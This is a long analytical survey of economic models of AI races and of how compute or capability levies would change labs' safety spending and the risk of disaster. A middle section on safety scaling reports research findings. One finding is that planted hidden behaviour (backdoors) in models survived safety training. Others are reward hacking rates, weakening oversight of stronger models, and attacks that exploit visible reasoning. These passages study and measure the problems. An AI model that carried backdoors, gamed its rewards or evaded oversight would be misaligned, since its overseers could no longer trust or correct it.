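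A capability levy lowers the risk in every row because it needs a weaker condition, which with these elasticities is only that θ is positive. If θ were zero, the levy would make models weaker but leave safety compute and the risk of disaster unchanged. If θ were negative, it would increase the risk. These results assume that officials can tell capability compute from safety compute, which labs would have good reason to prevent.

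The levy's effect on safety spending also depends on how fast labs can adjust. Labs commit to chips a year or more ahead, so suppose each lab in the θ = 1 example has already agreed to pay for its original 0.104 units of compute and must keep them. The 100 percent capability levy then shifts compute from capability to safety, raising safety compute by about 22 percent and cutting capability compute by about 25 percent. Risk drops to 13.5 percent. Once the contracts expire, the labs reduce their total compute, and safety compute ends up 13 percent below its starting point. Officials who measured safety spending after one year and again after four might therefore report opposite effects of the same levy, even though risk stayed below its original level throughout.

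Labs can offset safety advances in the same way. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others in which a safety breakthrough can leave the systems that companies deploy as risky as before. In the example here, the offset is only partial. If safety work became four times as productive and the labs kept their plans, the odds of safety would quadruple and the risk would fall from 16.7 to 4.6 percent. Instead, the labs cut safety compute by 47 percent and raise capability compute by 73 percent, and the risk falls only to 8.1 percent.

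### How safety scales with compute

In 2023, Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence that safety followed a power law. Researchers have since measured parts of the relationship, mostly on small models.

The best early evidence concerns adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this with models of many sizes that classified text, for example as spam or not. Larger models needed fewer training examples to become robust, but more compute. Size alone didn't reliably protect a model. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against one model than against another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker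 gained. The 2023 model has no attackers, so it leaves out the possibility that a levy makes defence more expensive while attackers pay nothing.

Canale (2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*) measured something very close to *k*. He set a target for each type of failure, such as letting no more than 10 percent of attacks succeed, and estimated the exponent that relates the safety compute needed to reach it to model size. An exponent of 0.6 means a model twice as large needs about 1.5 times as much safety compute. If the compute for building the model grows in proportion to its size, this exponent is *k*. He found no earlier paper that measured it directly.

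His estimates come from a new analysis of the data that Howe and colleagues published on Pythia, a family of open research models, and from his own experiments on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models.

| Failure to correct | Models (parameters) | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 14 million to 2.8 billion | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
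| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion (sycophancy) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 (stricter interval) |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | No estimate | Survived training at four of five sizes |

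Most of these exponents lie between 0 and 1, the range in which the two levies have opposite effects. Safety work takes more compute as models grow, so a capability levy would lower the risk. But its compute needs grow more slowly than those of capability work, so a compute levy would raise the risk. On the spam task, defence took about 0.3 percent of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest.

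Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and his data give several reasons not to make one. The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions rose with model size. His exploratory estimates at 72 billion parameters were 1.15 and 0.99, respectively, with wide intervals. The exponent for false answers also rose, to 0.57, when he set the target at half of each model's own error rate instead of a fixed rate, because larger models had started closer to the fixed target. His figures also leave out testing for failures, which took 45 to 71 percent of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

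He also shows mathematically that if total safety work is a sum of such power laws, the fastest-growing item eventually dominates it. One failure with an exponent of 1.2 would eventually add more to the total than five with exponents of 0.5. Averaging the rows of the table would therefore be a mistake. Hidden behaviour, which safety training handled worst, is also the only item without a usable estimate.

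However, developers who train larger models usually train them on more data as well. If data grow in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of size, so an exponent of 0.6 in size corresponds to a *k* of only 0.3. That lower *k* would make a compute levy look worse.

Evidence on other safety problems is less direct. In scalable oversight, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that when the supervised system was 400 points stronger on a scale like the one for chess ratings, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia and about 10 percent in two other games. Success rates fell further as the supervised system improved. This suggests a positive θ, at least when the supervisor doesn't improve at the same pace. The experiments didn't measure how much compute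 would restore the lost safety.

The training method can matter as much as model size, so an exponent measured with one method may not hold for another. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models were less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. Yet even the largest model, trained with an improved scoring rule, had a reward hacking rate of 11.9 percent.

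Some compute improves both performance and safety. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's reasoning models reason for longer before answering, and the share of successful attacks fell towards zero in many cases, though not all. In the model of identical labs, that looks like a negative θ. But in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning made models easier to attack when the attacker could read the reasoning. The sign of θ therefore depends on how a lab deploys its AI model.

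### Safety research by AI

AI systems can now do some safety research, so developers can use compute for safety work that once required human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. In seven days, two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The Claude agents reached 97 percent after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

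The result didn't carry over to a commercial model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to adapt the method properly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

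A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the project paid human researchers $150 an hour. However, all ten failures already had good tests, which let an agent try hundreds of methods, and most safety problems have no such test.

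If AI agents make safety results more responsive to compute, α rises and so does the threshold α/β, which makes a compute levy more likely to harm safety. But the same agents also do capability research, and if α and β rise together, the threshold may hardly move. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. In it, a more thorough setup of Claude Opus 5.0 found improvements worth 1.38 times as much compute as those found by the next-best setup, and cost 53 percent more. The uncertainty range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the more thorough setup may be no better.

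### Judging a real levy

For a compute levy, the first number to estimate is *k*. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of runaway AI progress, also suggests measuring the exponents of oversight research and not only its budget. Canale recommends using at least five model sizes that span a factor of 100, all trained in the same way. Estimating an exponent to within 0.1 would require knowing the safety compute needed at each size to within roughly 11 to 19 percent, and no regulator has such data for frontier models.

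Officials could detect an error in *k* by testing the labs' new models, but not by examining the labs' budgets. Suppose they believe that *k* is 1.3 when it is really 0.6, and a compute levy leads labs to halve both uses of compute. With α at 0.5, officials would expect the odds of safety to improve by 11 percent before the labs rebalance, but the odds would actually worsen by 13 percent. Nobody can observe the odds of a disaster, so officials would have to rely on substitutes, such as how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. They would also need to keep the tests unchanged, because an easier test could make the models appear safer when they were not.

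The main question about a capability levy is whether θ is positive. If officials wrongly assumed it was, labs would build weaker models under the levy without scoring any better on the same safety tests, and they would score worse if θ were negative.

The cost of a disaster relative to the prize, *d*, matters less for whether a levy raises or lowers the risk. Setting *d* to zero in the θ = 1 example raises the starting risk from 16.7 to 25.8 percent, but the compute levy still has no effect, and the capability levy lowers the risk to 21.6 percent. A wrong value of *d* would, however, be visible before any levy began, because the predicted share of compute that labs devote to safety would differ from the actual share. The example predicts 52 percent, whereas Anthropic reported devoting 6 percent of its research compute to safety.

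One way to fit the lower figure is to assume that safety work is far more productive. With the same elasticities and disaster cost, a lab would choose a 6 percent share if it put its own chance of causing a disaster at 1 percent. A 100 percent capability levy would then lower the combined risk of the two labs from 2.0 to 1.6 percent and cut safety compute by about a fifth, which is the same pattern as before but with much smaller risks. But labs might also spend 6 percent because they underestimate the danger or expect to bear little of the loss, and we can't tell from the share alone which explanation is right.

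Finally, a judge would need to know how much safety progress happens without compute set aside for it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under that assumption, halving the share slows learning by only 15 percent. In the model of Jensen and colleagues with α = 0.5, halving safety compute worsens the odds by 29 percent.

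For small changes, the assumption is similar to setting α to 0.25. With β at 0.5, that would lower the threshold for θ from 1 to 0.5, making a compute levy look considerably better. The half is assumed rather than estimated. If it is roughly right, labs that cut their safety compute under a levy should keep improving on safety tests at almost the old pace.

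## Counting the competitors and the prize for being first

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), one of the first formal models of an AI race, linked safety to the number of competitors. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* by Naudé and Dimitri (2018) summarises the model. Each team gets its capability by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and that team's safety level determines how likely a disaster is.

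Suppose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, every team knows the others', and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. The runner-up then drops all its precautions, so the leader can win only with a safety level no higher than its lead. The average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, the risk of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Teams have less reason to skimp on safety if they would rather see a rival win than a disaster happen. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar set-up, suggests they might have this preference if being first brings only a modest advantage.

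These teams don't buy compute, so a levy could affect them only by changing how many of them compete.

### More labs in the compute model

Labs do buy compute in the model of Jensen and colleagues. The table extends the earlier two-lab example to three and four labs, still with θ = 1 and a disaster that costs each lab as much as the prize is worth.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
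| Chance of disaster, no levy | 16.7% | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| Chance of disaster, 100% compute levy | 16.7% | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| Chance of disaster, 100% capability levy | 14.2% | 20.5% | 25.2% |
| A lab's expected payoff, no levy (prize = 1) | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Its payoff if it alone stopped | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.23 |

Here, risk rises with the number of labs mainly because each extra lab is another possible source of disaster. The number of labs doesn't affect whether a compute levy helps or harms, because that depends on how safety and performance scale inside each lab. A capability levy removes more risk when there are more labs, but even a 100 percent levy doesn't offset the risk from one extra competitor, so three labs that pay it are still more dangerous than two that pay no levy.

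A bigger prize also raises the risk. If the prize doubles and the loss from a disaster stays the same, the risk with two labs rises from 16.7 to 19.9 percent. The capability levy then lowers it to 16.8 percent, almost offsetting the increase.

With three or four labs, each lab expects to lose by taking part. It stays because if it stopped alone, it would still suffer from its rivals' disasters and would have no chance of the prize.

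### Resources and the critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar turning point in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and a disaster is more likely when it does. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win.

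Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also increases the risk of disaster when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can reduce that risk when there are fewer firms, because developers then have room to pursue safety alongside capability.

A levy that adds 10 percent to the price of compute reduces what a lab with a fixed compute budget can buy by about 9 percent. This would delay AGI however many competitors there are. It would also make AGI safer if the industry has more competitors than the critical number, but if it has fewer, a disaster would be more likely when AGI came. Dziuda concludes that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer, and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

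It is hard to tell whether the AI industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number, because the answer depends on what labs privately expect AGI to be worth to them. The Harris School of Public Policy notes that some lab leaders warn of catastrophe while racing towards it, which is how firms would behave if there were more of them than the critical number. But a firm that expected to profit might issue the same warnings.

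Polborn reached a different result in an earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper, danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players end up equally active, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so a levy would have an effect only if it changed that player's incentives. Since Polborn worked on both papers, the disagreement probably comes from their assumptions, and the claim that more labs always mean more risk is less secure than it may seem.

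### The hurdle for a month's delay

Gan quantifies the pressure to be early with a model in which each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research always gets 5 percent of compute, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If none occurs, every lab keeps its ordinary value as a business, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

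The value of a month is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, net of the longer exposure to danger. (For small risks, cumulative hazard is about the same as the probability of catastrophe.) A racing lab accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less money is worth for each month it is delayed. The contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

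The hurdle has three parts. The first is *r*, from discounting, because a delay postpones the lab's income. The second is (*N* − 1)*r*, from the hazard externality. A lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard its research adds, so it demands *N* times the reduction in hazard before it will wait. The third is κ(*N* − 1)π, from the contest, because a lab that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would lose ground and only *r* would remain.

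Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes three labs, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, and the prize is worth three times a lab's ordinary value. He sets κ at 0.075, the value at which three racing labs choose to put half their compute into research. At that value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

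| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, % a month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality, % a month | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contest, % a month | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Total hurdle, % a month | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Research share of compute | 11% | 50% | 95% (the maximum) |
| Takeoff period, months | 27.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

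Under a common rule, all labs would put 0.06 percent of their compute into research, no matter how many labs there were. The takeoff period would then last 69 months and carry a 6 percent risk.

These results assume that an extra lab adds no hazard of its own if everyone's research share stays the same. Gan also considers a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. A fourth lab would slow each lab slightly, but total risk would still rise because the fourth lab adds its own hazard.

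### A charge for arriving early

The same formula shows how large a levy would have to be to bring racing labs to the coordinated pace. The following calculation is an illustration and not one of Gan's results. Suppose a lab loses a fraction *c* of its expected payoff for each month it arrives before the coordinated date, with no rebate for arriving later. Arriving a month earlier then gains it

*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* − *c*

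and costs it one *N*th of the value of a month. At the coordinated pace the value of a month equals *r*, so the lab has no reason to speed up slightly if the gain equals *r*/*N*. Solving for the charge gives

*c* = (*N* − 1)(*r* + κπ)/*N*.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize's share of industry value, π | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Charge per month, share of expected payoff | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
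| Charge per month, example in dollars | $24 billion | $21 billion | $18 billion |

The dollar figures are based on an assumed value of $500 billion for each lab as a business and an assumed prize of $1.5 trillion for being first. With three labs, a lab that still finished in 18 months would lose about three quarters of its expected payoff.

The charge needed hardly changes with the number of labs, although the hurdle more than doubles between two labs and four. Each percentage point of charge lowers the hurdle by *N* points, so a levy has more effect where there are more labs. But the formula only rules out gains from speeding up slightly. With four labs, a rough check suggests that a lab could still gain a fraction of a percent by arriving about six months early, so the charge would have to be slightly higher than 2.6 percent.

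For three labs, only 0.17 points of the 2.7 percent levy offset the expected harm that one lab's haste does to the others. The other 2.5 points offset the reward for being first. Officials who set the levy equal to the expected harm alone would therefore set it much too low.

A smaller charge of 1.25 percent a month would still help. The hurdle for three labs drops to 4.5 percent, and at that level Gan's labs put 8 percent of their compute into research, take 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. The required charge is also much lower if racing is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a weaker contest is enough to explain why labs spend half their compute on research, and the charge falls to about 0.5 percent a month.

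No government can tax arrival dates, so in practice a levy would have to fall on research compute. The effect of research compute on the arrival date varies greatly with how much a lab already uses. In this model, raising research from 50 to 51 percent of compute brings arrival forward by 0.11 months, while raising it from 0.06 to 0.07 percent brings it forward by 1.3 months. To match a charge of 2.7 percent per month of earlier arrival, a levy would have to take 0.3 percent of a lab's payoff per percentage point of research at the racing pace, and more than a thousand times as much at the coordinated pace. A flat levy set at the lower rate would slow the labs but leave research far above 0.06 percent of their compute.

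Because safety's share of compute stays at 5 percent, the model cannot show whether a levy would raise or lower safety spending. The levy reduces risk only by giving safety research more time. A lab free to choose its safety share might change it in response, and Gan finds that labs required to spend more on safety race faster. The levy also has to apply to every lab, because rivals slow down only partly when one lab holds back alone.

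If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the charge would be unnecessary. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. Each would therefore take into account the whole hazard it adds, and Gan's labs would slow to the coordinated pace. Actual releases fall short of that because they come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals. Ending the contest while findings stayed private would leave research at 0.33 percent of compute and the risk at 12 percent, because each lab would still take into account only part of the hazard.

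### Costs that cancel out

A lab in Gan's model can make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a situation in which it can't. Two players are both able to deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to go first. Let *a* be the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value if it is, *S* the share of that value that goes to the follower, *I* the cost of deploying and *D* the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. The payoffs are

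Leader: (1 − *S*)*aV* − (1 − *a*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SaV* − (1 − *a*)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *a*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Each player wants to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*a*], regardless of the size of the catastrophe. Tan argues that this also holds with more than two players.

In a winner-takes-all race (*S* = 0) with *I* = 10 and *a* = 0.8, each player wants to go first once AGI is worth 12.5, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000. But the leader breaks even only at 37.5 if *D* is 100, and at 262.5 if *D* is 1,000. Between 12.5 and the break-even value, players deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

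A levy would also cancel out if each player owed the same amount whether it led or followed. If that amount is 10, the value at which they deploy stays at 12.5, but the leader's break-even value (with *D* = 100) rises from 37.5 to 50. The levy therefore makes the players poorer and widens the range in which they deploy at a loss. If only the leader owes the 10, the value at which they deploy doubles to 25.

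A compute levy on labs that own similar numbers of chips would therefore cancel out almost entirely. A capability levy would partly cancel out, because both labs would pay tax on the research they would have done anyway, and only the tax on the extra research needed to get ahead affects the decision. The monthly charge in the previous example doesn't cancel out, because a lab that hurries raises its own bill but not its rival's.

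Tan suggests two other ways to change the comparison. The first is a liability on the leader alone. A lab would post capital before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. In the example, the liability would have to be twice *D*, or 200, to delay deployment until AGI was worth more than both players' expected losses, which happens at a value of 62.5. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage haste. A levy of 40 on the leader alone would have the same effect as the liability of 200, because Tan's formula counts the liability only in the 20 percent of cases where the AGI is unsafe. The second way is to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of AGI's value would also raise the value at which the leader deploys to 62.5.

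*D* cancels out only if the risk is the same whoever deploys. If each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, *D* becomes a reason to race. With *D* = 100, the deployment value drops from 12.5 to 6.25, and a levy of 5 on the leader would only bring it back to 12.5. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic and xAI, who have presented joining the race as a way to make AI safer than their rivals would. If they believe this, a levy has to overcome a belief about safety as well as the desire for profit.

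### When two labs hold back

Greater danger can also restrain labs. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk disaster only while the more capable firm is ahead of it. The paper compares two patterns, racing and keeping pace with safety. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels both are, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, only keeping pace is an equilibrium. Keeping pace is also easier when safety advances faster and when firms care more about future profits.

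Danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm that pauses makes a disaster less likely and can respond if its rival doesn't pause.

Development costs nothing in this model, but its profit formula implies that a levy would have to narrow the gap in growth rates between racing and keeping pace with safety to make racing less attractive. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, keeping pace together is more profitable once that risk exceeds 5 percent a year, the difference between the growth rates. A capability levy that reduced growth to 8 and 4 percent would lower this threshold to 4 percent. A levy that took the same fraction of profits at every speed would leave it at 5 percent.

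Higher joint profits aren't enough to make firms hold back, because each firm must also resist the temptation to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. If officials measured research compute to tax it and published the results, they might help firms hold back even at a low tax rate. When the danger is intermediate, a small tax could have a large effect or none, depending on whether it led each firm to expect the other to hold back.

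### Labs that leave the race

A levy can also reduce the number of labs. Naudé and Dimitri model a contest in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. A team's strength is its "competition coefficient", *a*/*c* − *b*, where *a* is the highest chance of success its technology allows, *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *b* is the difficulty of the research. If teams care only about winning and must break even, only those with the highest coefficient take part. If the strongest team maximizes profit instead, it invests less, which can leave room for a weaker one.

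Suppose the strongest team has *a* = 0.6 and maximizes profit, a weaker one has *a* = 0.5 and only wants to win, and both have *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 1. Together they invest 0.4 times the value of the prize. A levy that raises costs by 10 percent reduces their investment by 11 percent, and both teams stay. The weaker team leaves only when the levy more than quadruples costs, and the stronger one only when costs reach six times their original level. At the rates in current American proposals, a levy would therefore change how much labs invest without driving out any labs except those already close to giving up.

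Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the winner's prize, at a rate that rises with how harmful the resulting AGI is. In their formula, a 50 percent tax on the prize reduces investment as much as doubling costs would, and a high enough rate makes every team drop out. The tax has this effect because teams cannot deduct their research costs, as they could under an ordinary profits tax.

Whether a lab's exit makes the race safer depends on the model. In Gan's calibration with no tax, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, but going from four to three lowers it only from 81 to 75. In Polborn's earlier model, losing a competitor makes the others more reckless unless only one remains. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer firms are safer, but a tax that drives a firm out could leave the industry below the critical number of firms, and the tax would then start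 to increase the risk. The effect also depends on who gets the departing lab's chips. Gan assumes that the remaining labs gain no compute, but if they buy the chips, the industry has the same resources in fewer hands.

A flat yearly fee for running a frontier lab would fit Dziuda's advice better than a charge per chip. It would discourage weaker labs from entering or staying without making extra compute for safety more expensive for the others. It would also protect established labs from new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics already expect government efforts to slow AI to have this effect.

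## Comparing competition in quantities with competition in prices

Labs race to be first, but they also sell access to their models, and the effect of a tax on safety spending may depend on how they compete for customers. Economists describe this competition in two main ways. In quantity competition (the Cournot model), each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total supply. In price competition (the Bertrand model), each firm sets a price and sells to everyone who wants to buy from it at that price.

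When firms compete in quantities, a firm does best to supply less if its rival supplies more, but when they compete in prices, it does best to cut its price if its rival does. Price competition is therefore usually fiercer. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that set prices, quantity competition suits markets where firms must decide on production far in advance, and price competition suits markets where they can easily expand production to meet demand.

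### Which kind fits AI services

The market for chips suggests that developers compete in quantities. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to computing power and chips, in deals it largely can't leave, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic's registration statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes a stock of compute that "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", and adds that compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit.

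When chips ran short in the spring of 2026, companies rationed access. Anthropic throttled its service at busy times, and GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its programming bot (Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*). In the textbook model of quantity competition, prices would have risen until the shortage disappeared. But labs were competing for users, so raising prices was dangerous (Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*). The quantity model therefore fits that period only roughly.

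The evidence for price competition grew from June. Semafor's *AI price war begins* described customers who saved up to 95 percent by using the best models only for complex tasks and cheap ones for the rest. DeepSeek had already cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent in late May (Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). In July OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80 percent and its mid-tier Terra by 20 percent, but left the price of its flagship unchanged (The Indian Express's *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models*).

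Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes the two companies responding to each other's price cuts. On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the already discounted price of its predecessor, and Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 a fifth below Opus 5. Woolf points out that programmers can switch models by changing a single setting. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models do equally well on most business tasks, so customers choose the cheaper one.

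Falling prices alone don't show that developers compete in prices, though, because efficiency gains also lower prices under quantity competition. If a chip can produce twice as many tokens, supply rises and the price falls. OpenAI attributed its July cuts partly to greater efficiency, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less compute to serve. The cuts also don't look like the extreme form of price competition, in which identical products sell at cost. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic said its September cuts had preserved its margins.

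The two models can also describe different stages of the same business. In a standard economic result, firms that first build capacity and then set prices can reach the same outcome as firms that compete in quantities, as long as capacity stays tight. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, showed that when two firms sell competing products, each does better by offering customers a binding contract for a quantity than one for a price, whatever the other does. A lab's chip contract is only loosely similar, because it commits the lab to its suppliers, not to its customers.

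In Klemperer and Meyer (1986), *Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition*, two firms each choose whether to set a price or a quantity. Without uncertainty, there can be equilibria in which both set prices, both set quantities, or one does each. AI labs face considerable uncertainty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's future need for compute a "cone of uncertainty".

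Quantity competition seems to be the better approximation for the most advanced AI models while chips stay scarce. Price competition fits small models better, because many suppliers offer close substitutes. A levy that lasted for years would apply under both kinds of competition, so it is useful to know how much its effect on safety spending depends on the kind of competition.

### Safety as something customers pay for

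*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses safety under quantity competition. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which use it to lower their costs. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident loses the agency money or damages its reputation, and more safety training makes accidents rarer.

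The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every customer. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms can add their own safety training, using data better suited to their business, and finally decide how much to produce.

Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, even though they only move from one firm to another within the industry.

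The size of this effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. Suppose accident costs halve when the amount of safety data doubles, and the products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Each of two firms then collects 29 percent more safety data than would be best for their joint profit. With five firms, each collects almost twice as much as would be best for the industry, but 20 percent less than each firm in the two-firm case, because it has a smaller share of the market over which to spread the cost. More competition can therefore lead firms to invest more than is best for the industry while reducing what each one invests.

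The provider may invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but shares the benefit with its customers when they bargain over fees. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the effective value of the provider's data grows with the square root of the amount, and both sides invest. The provider then trains on only a fraction of the safety data that would be best for the industry: a quarter if it charges a flat fee, and about 18 percent if it charges per token. Firms resist a higher token fee harder than a higher flat fee, because it raises their unit costs and puts them at a disadvantage against their rivals.

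Fines and subsidies both raise safety investment in this model. When the firms do the investing, doubling the cost of an avoidable accident has the same effect as halving the cost of safety data. Under the assumptions above, each raises safety data by 41 percent. But fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits and need public money. A fine for accidents that training could not prevent can reduce investment, because it makes the whole business less profitable. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing, since the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. A subsidy works only if it goes to the side whose investment determines the final level of safety.

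Tsoy doesn't analyse a tax on compute, but the formulas suggest that if compute were the only cost of safety training, a tax that made compute 10 percent more expensive would reduce the firms' safety data by just under 5 percent. A tax on the chips that serve customers would reduce safety data further, because the firms would sell less and gain less from each accident they avoided.

These results cover lesser harms, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. They also depend on customers facing some obstacle to switching providers. If customers could switch freely, competing providers would cut prices until they gained nothing from serving customers, and they would leave the market. This assumption doesn't fit well with Woolf's programmers, who can switch by changing a single setting, although limited capacity can also keep customers from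 switching.

The provider in Tsoy's model also does not choose how capable to make its AI, so predicting the effect of a capability levy requires a model in which the same lab chooses both capability and safety.

### Two labs that sell capability and safety

The following illustration is a calculation for this purpose and not a published result. Two identical labs sell competing AI services. Each chooses an amount of capability work, *x*, and an amount of safety work, *s*, and both make customers willing to pay more. The price a lab can charge is

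*p* = 1 + *x* + *s* − *q* − γ · (rival's *q*).

Here *q* is the amount the lab sells, and γ (gamma) measures how similar the two services are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The units are arbitrary, and for simplicity serving a customer costs nothing. Each lab's bill for capability and safety work is

*k*(*x*² + *s*²)/2 + δ*xs* + *tx*.

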